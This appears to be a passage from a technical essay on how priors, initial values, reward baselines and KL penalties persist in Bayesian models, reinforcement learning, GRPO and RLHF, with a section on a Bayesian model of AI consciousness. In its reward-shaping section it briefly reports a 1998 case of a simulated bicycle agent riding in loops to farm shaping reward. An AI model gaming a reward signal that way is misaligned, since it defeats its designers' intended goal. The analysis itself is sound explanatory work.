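Each extra measurement on the positive side multiplies the odds of +2.83 against −2.83 by about 34. The surplus of positive over negative measurements follows a random walk, so the posterior puts almost all its probability on one wrong value, later switches to the other, and never stops switching. The average of the measurements, however, is typically within about 0.1 of the true centre after 900 measurements.

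Some flexible priors avoid this problem. Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that a posterior converges on the truth under two conditions. The prior must give positive probability to distributions close to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood lost by using the wrong distribution, and the data must in principle be able to distinguish the truth from the alternatives. Many commonly used priors meet these conditions, but a designer has to check them, because a prior can include distributions near every possible shape and still fail to meet them.

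### Correlated data

The formula κ/(κ+n) counts independent observations. If every pair of observations has correlation ρ, then n of them carry only as much information about the mean as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and stops.

In the blood pressure example, the prior carried as much weight as nine patients. A thousand independent readings would cut its share to 0.9 per cent. But if a nurse takes all the readings with one cuff that may read high or low, and this shared error gives them a correlation of 0.1, a thousand readings carry only as much weight as 9.9 independent ones. The prior's share is then 48 per cent, and even unlimited readings would leave it at 9/19, or 47 per cent. Splitting the readings between two cuffs with independent errors would lower that limit to 31 per cent, which adding patients on the first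 cuff could not do. As with the scale, the cuff's error adds to every reading, and the readings alone cannot reveal it.

Correlation that fades with distance is less serious. If each reading in a long series has a correlation of 0.9 with the next, 0.81 with the one after, and so on, the prior's influence still disappears, but this takes about 19 times as many readings as it would if they were independent.

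An analyst who overlooks the correlation will calculate the prior's share as 0.9 per cent and report a very narrow posterior. The prior has almost no effect on that estimate, but the cuff's error biases it instead.

### The form of the model

A designer who chooses a straight line as a model gives every curve a prior probability of zero. More data can change the line's slope and height, but no setting of them produces a curve. A neural network has the same limit, because its designer fixes which functions it can represent before training begins.

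Rocha and colleagues trained small networks of fixed width to approximate the function x². The output of these networks is always a chain of straight pieces, with at most twelve breakpoints where the slope can change, however much data they are trained on. Increasing the training data from 5 points to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of usable breakpoints rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the gain came from placing the breakpoints better.

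Outside the training range, the network continues its last straight piece. If the data cover −3 to 3, even a line with the correct height and slope at x = 3 reaches only 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. More data between −3 and 3 will not make the line bend. The restriction helps if the true function is itself a straight line, and Rocha and colleagues note that such networks can extrapolate linear functions correctly when the training data are varied enough.

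People often check for uncertainty by training several networks and comparing their answers, but this can miss the problem because the networks all share the restriction. In another of Rocha and colleagues' tests, on a wave pattern, the exact rule determined the answers to 56.3 per cent of questions far from the training data. Ensembles of deep networks got those questions wrong with high confidence.

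A designer can instead give several model forms positive prior probability and use the data to update their weights. This works when the forms make different predictions about data that someone will collect. If two forms fit equally well over the observed range, as rival growth curves for AI progress may, they keep the relative weights the designer gave them.

### A single yes-or-no hypothesis

Some questions concern one fact instead of a rate. Suppose two dealers disagree about whether a painting is by a certain master. The first gives this a probability of 0.05 and the second 0.50. A laboratory finds a pigment that is 12 times as probable if the painting is genuine. For a hypothesis H and independent pieces of evidence E₁ to E_k,

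$$\log\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\log\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{P(E_i\mid H)}{P(E_i\mid \text{not }H)}$$

As with the doctors and the medical test, the evidence raises the dealers' probabilities, to 0.39 and 0.92, but leaves the gap between their log-odds unchanged at 2.94 (in natural logarithms). To reach 0.92, the sceptic would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19, the same ratio that moves a prior of 0.05 to even odds.

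The prior also persists in full on the log-odds scale when the question is about a rate. In the drug trial, the log-odds between a rate of 0.4 and a rate of 0.7 always include the prior log-odds. But each new patient adds another term, and over a long trial their sum grows until the prior is negligible beside it. A dealer judging a painting has only a few tests, some of which may overlap, so the prior remains a large part of the total even after the last one.

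### The Digital Consciousness Model

Whether an AI system is conscious is a question of this kind, and people's priors on it differ enormously. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) presents a Bayesian model of the question from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The paper defines consciousness as subjective experience, the capacity to have feelings or sensations.

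The model's top layer is consciousness, which a system either has or lacks. Below it are 20 general features, such as attention and intelligence, then 70 subfeatures, and finally 206 indicators, such as performance on a test of visual puzzles. Experts gave the probability that large language models of 2024 have each indicator. A program uses these probabilities to generate hundreds of random sets of yes-or-no values for the indicators, and this evidence passes up through the layers to consciousness.

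The weight of a feature depends on which of 13 "stances" on consciousness one takes. Some stances are scientific theories, and others are informal views, such as the view that consciousness goes with resembling a living organism. The designers rated the link between each feature and stance in words, then converted the words into numbers. At the strongest rating, finding a feature multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 45, and at a weak one by 1.2. The final figure is an average over stances, weighted by how plausible 13 experts found each.

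Every system starts with a prior of 1/6, or about 0.17. Shiller and colleagues chose this value partly because it spreads the results out and makes them easy to compare, and they do not claim that it is the right prior. With this prior, the median posterior was 0.08 for the 2024 language models, 0.49 for chickens, 0.85 for humans and 0.006 for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

They then reran the model with priors of 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and found the posteriors highly sensitive to the change. Their published likelihood ratios show roughly how sensitive. The ratios are 0.05 for ELIZA, 0.43 for the language models, 4.6 for chickens and 28.33 for humans. Applying them to each prior gives:

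| Prior | ELIZA | 2024 language models | Chickens | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.996 |

These are approximations, because the model averages over stances and has no single likelihood ratio. For humans, the model's own posterior is 0.95 at a prior of 50 per cent. For the language models, raising the prior from 10 to 90 per cent raises the posterior from 0.05 to 0.79, a persistence share of 0.94 in probability. Shiller and colleagues therefore say it would be a mistake to conclude that language models have an 8 per cent chance of being conscious.

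They put more trust in two results that held across priors. The evidence lowered the probability for language models and ELIZA and raised it for chickens and humans, and the ordering of the four systems stayed the same. For one stance and one set of indicator values, Bayes' rule guarantees both results, since a likelihood ratio below 1 lowers any prior, a ratio above 1 raises it, and a larger ratio gives a larger posterior from the same prior. Averaging across stances removes the guarantee. If two equally weighted stances give likelihood ratios of 10 and 0.1, the average posterior is 0.34 for a prior of 1/6 and 0.73 for a prior of 0.9, so the same evidence seems to favour consciousness under the first prior and count against it under the second. The model's overall direction could therefore have flipped with the prior, and the fact that it did not is a finding about the model's inputs.

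One stance, which ties consciousness to looping information, was an exception. The evidence favoured language models under a prior centred on 50 per cent but disfavoured them under a more confident prior with the same centre. Shiller and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty within the stance and to the fact that a weaker prior shifts more easily. But when the model assesses one system at a time, only the mean of the prior matters in its equations, so random variation between runs seems a likelier cause.

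The choice of stance affects the result about as much as the prior does. With the same prior of 1/6, the median posterior for language models ranged from 0.02 to 0.57 across stances, about a 65-fold range in likelihood ratios. By comparison, moving the prior from 10 to 90 per cent multiplies the prior odds by 81. The results also depend on how words are converted into numbers. When the designers merged their strongest categories with the next strongest and their moderate ones with the weak, one theory's figure for humans fell from about 0.80 to about 0.40, though the overall pattern remained similar.

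The model also treats indicators as independent once the subfeature above them is known, although many probably have a common cause. Shiller and colleagues compare the resulting risk of double counting to Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Grouping indicators under shared subfeatures reduces the double counting but does not remove it. Any that remains pushes the likelihood ratios too far from 1, so the true evidence does even less to bring people with different priors together than those ratios imply.

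*The Economist* used the same model and indicators in August 2026, with updated data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version. In September, a group that includes one of the model's designers published a separate framework, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026). It sorts theories by the level of a system's organisation on which, according to each theory, consciousness depends. The user divides credence among five levels, from outward behaviour to the relation between an organism and its surroundings, and a Bayesian network combines it with the evidence. Assessments of current language models range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. Chandaria and colleagues stress that this range measures sensitivity to those assumptions and is not an estimate of the probability of consciousness. The user's division of credence affects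 the result as much as their reading of the evidence.

### Defaults in statistical software

The designers of these models published their priors and tested others, whereas a software default can go unnoticed. In scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library for the programming language Python, the standard tool for predicting yes-or-no outcomes is logistic regression. It gives each input a coefficient, the amount by which one more unit of that input changes the log-odds of a yes. According to scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, the program by default adds a penalty for large coefficients, with a strength setting C of 1. For coefficients w_j, it minimises

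$$\tfrac12\sum_j w_j^2+C\times(\text{negative log-likelihood of the data})$$

This gives the most probable coefficients under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance C.

A user who wanted to turn the penalty off posted a data set of eight rows, divided into two groups of four. The first group has one yes and the second has three. Without a penalty, the coefficient for belonging to the second group is 2.20, which reproduces the observed rates of 25 and 75 per cent. With the default penalty, the coefficient is 0.67 and the fitted rates are 42 and 58 per cent. If the proportions stay the same, the default coefficient rises to 1.75 with 80 rows and 2.14 with 800, so here the data eventually outweigh the prior.

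How quickly the data outweigh the prior depends on the predictor's units. Suppose the log-odds of a disease rise by 0.05 with each year of age. If the user records age in years, the coefficient is 0.05, which is close to the centre of the prior, so the penalty hardly affects it. If the user records age in centuries, the same relationship has a coefficient of 5, five standard deviations from the centre.

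The user's request appears in *Suggestion*, a thread on scikit-learn's GitHub page. One developer replied that a penalty always makes the solver faster, and that interest in the coefficients belongs to statistical analysis, which is not really the library's focus. Without a penalty, the calculation can become ill-posed and very slow. One user with a background in statistics said the default was very surprising to people coming from other statistical software. In 2019 another user found that his own program matched scikit-learn's answers only after he added the penalty, and he asked whether the penalty was necessary with enough data. Mueller (2019), in *LogisticRegression*, replied for the developers that users could now switch the penalty off and that he had opened a request to improve the documentation. According to the current documentation, the penalty applies by default, and setting C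 to infinity removes it.

Gelman (2019), in *The default prior for logistic regression coefficients in Scikit-learn*, defends the default if users first put their inputs on a common scale and can easily see what the default is. He argues that weaker priors give noisier estimates and poorer predictions. They also help less with separation, where an input predicts the outcome perfectly in the sample. If all four cases in one group were "yes" and all four in the other were "no", the unpenalised coefficient would grow without limit, while the default gives 1.35.

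The epidemiologist Sander Greenland disagreed in the same exchange. In a study of whether a drug causes harm, the analyst includes age and sex to remove their influence from the comparison. A prior that shrinks their coefficients towards zero leaves some of that influence in, which can bias the estimate for the drug. Greenland would limit a default to about two observations' worth of information, which is still enough to deal with separation. He also expected users to miss the distortion and to defend their results by saying they had followed acceptable defaults. The two positions partly reflect different goals, since shrinkage that improves a prediction can distort a causal estimate.

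Scikit-learn's Lasso, a method for predicting numerical outcomes, also penalises large coefficients, and data never outweigh its default penalty. In *Difference in normalization between Lasso and LogisticRegression + L1* (2019), a mailing-list thread, Jesse Livezey pointed out that Lasso divides its measure of error by the number of rows, whereas logistic regression does not. In Bayesian terms, Lasso's prior grows stronger at the same rate as the data. For a single input scaled to have a mean square of 1, the default penalty of 1 subtracts 1 from any coefficient larger than 1. If the true coefficient is 3, Lasso therefore returns about 2, whether it has a thousand rows or a billion.

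## Initial values and reward baselines in reinforcement learning

The models discussed so far do not affect which data they receive. In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Its early reward estimates affect which data it collects later. A starting value can therefore determine what the program ends up doing, even after that value no longer affects the estimates.

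### Initial value estimates

Suppose a program repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. For each machine it keeps a value estimate Q, its current figure for the average payout. After a play that pays r, it updates the estimate for that machine:

$$Q\leftarrow Q+\alpha\,(r-Q)$$

The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest payout. The right-hand side equals (1−α)Q + αr, so each update multiplies the weight of the old value by 1−α. After n updates from a starting value Q₀,

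$$Q_n=(1-\alpha)^n\,Q_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-i}\,r_i$$

The persistence share of the starting value, meaning its weight in the estimate after n plays, is (1−α)ⁿ. With α = 0.1, it is 12 per cent after 20 plays and under 1 per cent after 44. The rule discounts old payouts at the same rate, so at this α the estimate never becomes more precise than a plain average of 19 payouts.

A program can keep a plain average instead by using a step size of 1/n on the nth play. The first play then has a step size of 1 and replaces Q₀ completely. With a step size of 1/(κ+n), Q₀'s share of the estimate after n plays is κ/(κ+n), the same as the share of the prior mean under a beta prior with concentration κ. An engineer who picks a step size therefore also decides how strong a prior the starting value is.

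### Optimistic starting values

These shares assume fixed payouts, but the program's choices determine which payouts it sees. Suppose machine A always pays 0.4, machine B always pays 0.6, and the program always plays the machine with the higher estimate. Both estimates start at 0. If the program plays A first, A's estimate rises to 0.04 while B's stays at 0, so the program plays A forever. If the program keeps a plain average instead, A's starting value disappears after one play, but the program still never plays B, so B's estimate stays at its starting value.

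If both estimates start at 1, every payout is lower than the estimate, so each play lowers that machine's estimate and the program soon switches to the other. With α = 0.1, the program plays A 11 times in the first 47 plays. A's estimate is then below 0.6, and because B's estimate never falls below 0.6, the program plays only B from then on.

Engineers call this technique optimistic initial values. The starting values are deliberately too high, since neither machine pays 1, and that error leads the program to the better machine. The alternative is to make the program choose at random on, say, one play in ten, a rule known as ε-greedy. The program then finds B from either starting point, and the starting values affect only how long that takes. Optimistic values also prompt exploration only at the start, so if A began to pay 0.9 after a thousand plays, a program without random choices would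 keep playing B.

### Reward shaping

In many tasks the reward comes only after a long sequence of actions, such as finding the way out of a maze. The program then keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for each action a in each state s, such as a position in the maze. A common update rule, Q-learning, is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right)$$

where s′ is the next state and γ, usually just under 1, discounts later rewards. Designers often add extra rewards for apparent progress, which is called reward shaping. This can go wrong. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, which rode in loops to collect the extra reward again and again.

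Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′. Moving towards the goal earns a bonus, and moving away incurs a matching charge. Over a whole sequence of moves the potentials of the intermediate states cancel:

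$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

Potential-based shaping rewards add up to a total that depends only on the first state. This holds for endless tasks with bounded potentials and γ below 1, and for tasks that end if the final state has a potential of 0. From a given first state, every policy (a rule for choosing actions) therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of shaping reward can change the best policy in some environments.

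Adding potential-based shaping rewards throughout learning has the same effect as choosing different starting values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) compares two programs that learn from the same experiences. One receives the shaping rewards, and the other instead starts with its estimates higher by Φ(s). In the second program's first update, the extra starting value adds γΦ(s′) through the next state's estimate and subtracts Φ(s) through the current one, and the total, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), is the shaping reward. By induction, the two programs' estimates change by the same amount at every step. If the probability of each action depends only on differences between the estimates in a state, as it does under ε-greedy and most other common rules, the two programs also behave identically.

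So the designer's advice doesn't change the best policy, but it can greatly change how long the program takes to find it. Wiewiora notes that in tasks with a goal to reach, starting values that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic values and no randomness in the environment, the search time grows only polynomially.

Reward shaping can be slow to help even with a perfect potential if the initial value estimates are poorly chosen. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the true optimal values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. Optimal moves then have a shaped value of 0, and all other moves have a negative one. If the estimates also start at 0, every untried move looks as good as the best, so the agent has to try each one to rule it out. Starting slightly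 below 0 avoids this, because the estimate for the first optimal move the agent tries rises above the others. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) similarly reports that, under ε-greedy exploration, learning speed depends on how optimistic the starting values are relative to the potential.

### Subtracting a baseline from the reward

Language-model training usually adjusts the policy directly instead of choosing actions from a table of estimates. The policy π assigns a probability π(a) to each action a, and this probability depends on adjustable weights. After each action, a policy-gradient method moves the weights in the direction that makes that action more probable, by an amount proportional to the reward r. The update is r∇log π(a), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Averaged over the policy's actions, the update points in the direction that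 raises the expected reward fastest.

Designers usually subtract a number b, the reward baseline, from the reward first. If b does not depend on the action, it has no effect on the average update:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[b\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\right]=b\sum_a\pi(a)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

$$=b\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so pushing all of them up by the same force moves none of them.

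The usual reason to subtract a baseline is to reduce noise. Suppose a policy chooses evenly between two actions with rewards of 101 and 100. Without a baseline, the updates to the log-odds of the better action are +50.5 and −50 before multiplying by the step size. Their average, +0.25, has the right sign, but detecting it takes a great many samples. With a baseline of 100.5, both updates are exactly +0.25.

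### Which policy the learning settles on

The proof concerns the average over all actions the policy might take, but a training run uses only one sequence of samples, and each update changes which samples come next. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that, as a result, the baseline can determine which policy the learning converges to.

Their simplest case has two slot machines that always pay 1 and 0, and uses natural policy gradient, which in effect divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. The program starts at even odds with a step size of 0.1. With a baseline of −1, playing the good machine raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.60, and playing the bad one lowers it to 0.45. With a baseline of 0.5, playing either machine raises it to 0.525. The average change in log-odds is +0.1 for both baselines, consistent with the proof. But with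 the baseline of −1, playing either machine makes the program more likely to play it again, because even a payout of 0 exceeds the baseline. A program that happens to play the bad machine a few times may therefore never return to the good one.

Chung and colleagues ran this case 100 times at each of three step sizes, with 200 steps per run. When the baseline was −1, 5 per cent of runs settled on the bad machine at the smallest step size, 14 per cent at the middle one and 22 per cent at the largest. They also proved that the probability of playing the bad machine for ever is above zero, so more steps would not correct every run. Any fixed baseline strictly between 0 and 1 prevents this.

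The choice of baseline can affect which policy is learned, as well as how noisy the updates are. With three machines that pay 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline that minimises the variance of the updates can fall below 0.7. Choosing the second machine then makes it more likely to be chosen again, and some runs settle on it. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 gives noisier updates, but every update makes the best machine more likely to be chosen, and Chung and colleagues proved that learning then reaches the best policy with probability 1. Consistent with this, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) finds that subtracting the policy's current expected reward makes natural policy gradient converge to the best policy, mainly by making the updates less aggressive, since their variance is unbounded with or without the baseline.

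The theorems cover slot machines, but Chung and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulated ten-by-ten grid divided into four rooms. Goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 were in rooms next to the start, and a goal worth 1 was in the far room. With a baseline 1 below the minimum-variance baseline, the program got stuck on a policy that reached no goal in the time allowed. It earned more with higher baselines, but still did not fully converge to the best policy.

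A baseline has a lasting effect only when it keeps the program from collecting the data that would correct it. Chung and colleagues show that, in slot-machine problems, the program converges on the best action with any bounded baseline if it draws its training samples from a separate policy that keeps every action probable enough, and corrects the updates for the difference between the two policies. Random plays made the starting values of the slot machines harmless in a similar way.

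### Group averages in language-model training

Many current language models learn through GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero model. For each question the model writes a group of G answers, and a program or reward model scores them. Each answer's update is then proportional to its advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

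The baseline is the group mean, which includes the answer's own reward, so the two-line proof does not quite apply. But Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with G answers per question, subtracting the group mean gives exactly (G−1)/G times the result of subtracting the mean reward of the other answers. That mean does not depend on the answer when each answer has its own separate reward. With eight answers per question, the only effect of including the answer's own reward is to multiply every update by 7/8.

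Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives more weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because their rewards vary little. They found a second bias in GRPO, which also divides each answer's update by its length. Long wrong answers therefore receive a smaller penalty per word than short ones, so training can make wrong answers longer. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions.

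*SocialRL* (2026) shows that in large groups GRPO recovers the correct direction up to a positive scale factor. This factor is harmless for a single question, but it varies between questions and so changes what training maximises. For right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, Bay and Yearick give the objective for a question with success rate p as 2 arcsin √p instead of p. An update might raise the success rate on one question from 5 to 10 per cent and lower it on another from 50 to 44 per cent. Average accuracy would fall, but the arcsine objective would rise by 0.19 on the first question and fall by only 0.12 on the second, so the total objective rises. Larger groups do not remove this effect. It would stop mattering only if the model could get every question right, because both objectives reach their maximum there.

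A designer may want the extra weight on hard questions. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of gradient weight on extreme questions from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. The effect in a real run is less clear. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an ablation with a one-billion-parameter model in which dropping both divisions gave accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for standard GRPO. Those gaps are about as large as the differences between random seeds, and the runs lasted only 80 steps.

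Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, point out that the group mean is also a biased baseline. When all answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the group contributes nothing. In the remaining groups, the mean overstates the success rate on hard questions. For a question with a success rate of 0.05 and groups of eight, the mean of these groups averages 0.15. A correct answer then gets an average advantage of 0.83 before any division, while using the true success rate would give 0.95.

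But 0.83 is 7/8 of 0.95, the same harmless factor as before. The omitted groups contributed zero, so omitting them does not change the direction of the average update. Yang and colleagues limit their claim to the groups that remain. Their remedy, which puts more weight on hard questions, improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. It probably helps by reweighting the questions rather than by correcting an error in the average gradient.

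Subtracting a baseline distorts training when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group, as when a designer rewards variety. Changing one answer then changes the other answers' rewards, and therefore the baseline, so the proof that a baseline doesn't bias the gradient fails. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to reproduce the distribution of people's answers to survey questions. The reward is higher for answers that more people gave, and lower for an answer that matches another in its group. With two answers per question, a match lowers both rewards by the same amount, so subtracting the mean cancels the penalty and leaves only the reward for popular answers.

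Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that if people split 60 to 40, the model will give the majority answer every time. With groups of eight it predicts a split of 73 to 27, and even with groups of unlimited size it predicts 70 to 30. In the experiment with two answers per question, GRPO raised the squared error from the untrained model's 0.20 to 0.49. When they then credited each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, the error fell to 0.08.

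### The arbitrary zero of a reward model

Reward models in RLHF usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a person preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ for a prompt x is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]}}$$

The reward model's predicted preferences depend only on the difference between answers' scores. Adding any amount C(x) to the scores of all answers to the same prompt x leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Preference data therefore cannot identify the zero point, and the one produced by the designer's starting weights and training settings can persist in full in the raw scores.

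Adding a term C(x) that depends only on the prompt x does not change which policy is best. It shifts every policy's expected reward on x by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model, states this as a lemma, and it still holds with the usual penalty for departing from the reference model. GRPO removes C(x) even in a finite run, because it subtracts the group mean, which shifts by the same amount as each score.

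Without a baseline, C(x) can affect the updates again in the way Chung and colleagues described. Raising every score by 1 has the same effect on the updates as a baseline of −1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends subtracting the mean score from each score to stabilise training.

The zero point also matters when designers combine several reward models. A cautious designer might score each answer by the lowest score that any model gives it. If one model gives two answers 6 and 5, and another gives them 1 and 2, the lowest scores are 1 and 2, so the second answer wins. If the second model's scores were both 10 higher, the lowest scores would be 6 and 5, and the first answer would win. Comparisons between answers can't rule out this shift, because it leaves the difference between the model's scores unchanged. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) therefore adds a small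 penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a similar term when it trains an ensemble of reward models, because their scores could otherwise drift apart even when the models agree about the answers.

### What "reward baseline" can mean

A developer who reports a reward baseline of 0.5 could mean that the training program subtracts 0.5 from every reward. This doesn't change the average update or the best policy, though a finite run can still get stuck on a worse policy. The developer could also mean that value estimates start at 0.5. The effect of that starting value fades for actions the program keeps trying, but the estimate stays at 0.5 for actions it never tries.

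"Baseline" can also refer to a particular answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* mentions earlier work that subtracted the score of a human-written answer to the same prompt. Subtracting this score does not change the optimal policy either, because the score does not depend on the model's answer. The paper also evaluates its models by how often a judge prefers their answers to a baseline answer. A weaker baseline raises this win rate without changing the model.

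A bonus of 0.5 for answers that cite a source depends on the answer, so it changes which policy is best, and further training makes the model cite sources more consistently. The bonus is therefore not a baseline in any of these senses, even if a developer calls it part of the baseline reward.

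## The reference model as a prior in RLHF

RLHF adds a penalty for departing from the reference model. Unlike subtracting a baseline from the reward, this penalty changes the best policy, making it a compromise between the reward and the reference model. The formula for this policy has the same algebraic form as Bayes' rule.

### The objective and its solution

For a prompt x, let π(y|x) be the probability of answer y under the model in training, and π_ref(y|x) its probability under the reference model. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

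$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

averaged over prompts. The reward model supplies the score r, and the designer picks β, the price of departing from the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log ratio of the two probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

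It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 90 per cent and answer B 10 per cent, the reward for B is higher by 1, and β is 1. Raising B to 23 per cent adds 0.13 to the expected reward and incurs a divergence penalty of 0.07, for a net gain of 0.06. Raising B to 50 per cent adds 0.40 but incurs a penalty of 0.51, so the result is worse than no training.

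To find the optimum, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all answers. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives, for each prompt,

$$-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*. The optimal policy is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

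Some papers write β for the inverse of this quantity. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) uses the factor exp(β·r) and a penalty of 1/β, so a large β there means a weak penalty.

### RLHF as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read π_ref as a prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. In log-odds, the solution for two answers is

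$$\log\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}+\frac{r(B)-r(A)}{\beta}$$

This is the same sum as for the dealers judging a painting, so the reference model's persistence share in log-odds is exactly 1 at every β. In probability, it depends heavily on β. The table compares a reference model that gives B 10 per cent with one that gives it 20 per cent:

| β | B's final share, from 10% | B's final share, from 20% | Persistence share in probability |
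|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 40% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 65% | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 99.98% | 0.002 |

An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, just as a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Language models never give a string a probability of exactly zero, but they can come close. If an answer has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward 1 higher than every other answer's, it reaches even odds only when β, the weight on the KL penalty, falls to about 0.07.

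The analogy with Bayes' rule is imperfect because a likelihood is the probability of observed data, whereas exp(r/β) is a score the designer has scaled. Korbak and colleagues treat this score as evidence for the hypothesis that the policy is optimal. More human comparisons make the reward model more accurate but do not lower β, so the reference model's influence does not fade with data as κ/(κ+n) does. With a perfect reward model and β = 1, B would still end at 23 per cent.

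Training also only approximates the optimum. Maximising the objective is a form of variational inference, a search for the closest match to a posterior among the distributions the model can represent, and π* may not be one of them. Korbak and colleagues see an advantage of their view in how it distinguishes a badly chosen target from a failure to reach it.

They also mention that expected reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, a regularity their account does not yet explain. The formula for π* gives this relation in the simple case where scores under the reference model follow a normal distribution. If their standard deviation is σ, the optimum at a divergence of D has an expected reward σ√(2D) higher than the reference model's. That makes the regularity less puzzling, though it was found in models partway through training, which may not be at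 the optimum for any β.

### Preference collapse

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if B's reward is 1 higher than A's, 73 per cent of people prefer B. But if the reference model gives B 10 per cent of the time and A the rest, a model trained with a KL penalty weight of β = 1 gives B only 23 per cent of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the reference model passes on its bias in this way even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. The trained model matches those preferences only if β is 1 and the reference model gives all answers equal probability, which no language model does.

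Changing β does not solve the problem. In the example, a β of 0.31 would give B its 73 per cent, but that β depends on the 90 to 10 start, so it would be wrong for other prompts. With no penalty, the best policy turns even a 51 to 49 preference into 100 to 0. Xiao and colleagues also prove that replacing the KL divergence with other divergences from the same general family does not remove the bias.

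They use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the reference model is so one-sided that the trained model virtually ignores a minority preference. To see how common this is, they sampled two answers to each prompt and compared the answers' probabilities. The reference model usually gave one of the two nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. A likely reason is length, because each extra word multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. This measurement is hard to interpret as a bias about opinions, because a model can express one opinion in thousands of wordings, and two wordings may differ enormously in probability even if the opinions they express are about equally probable.

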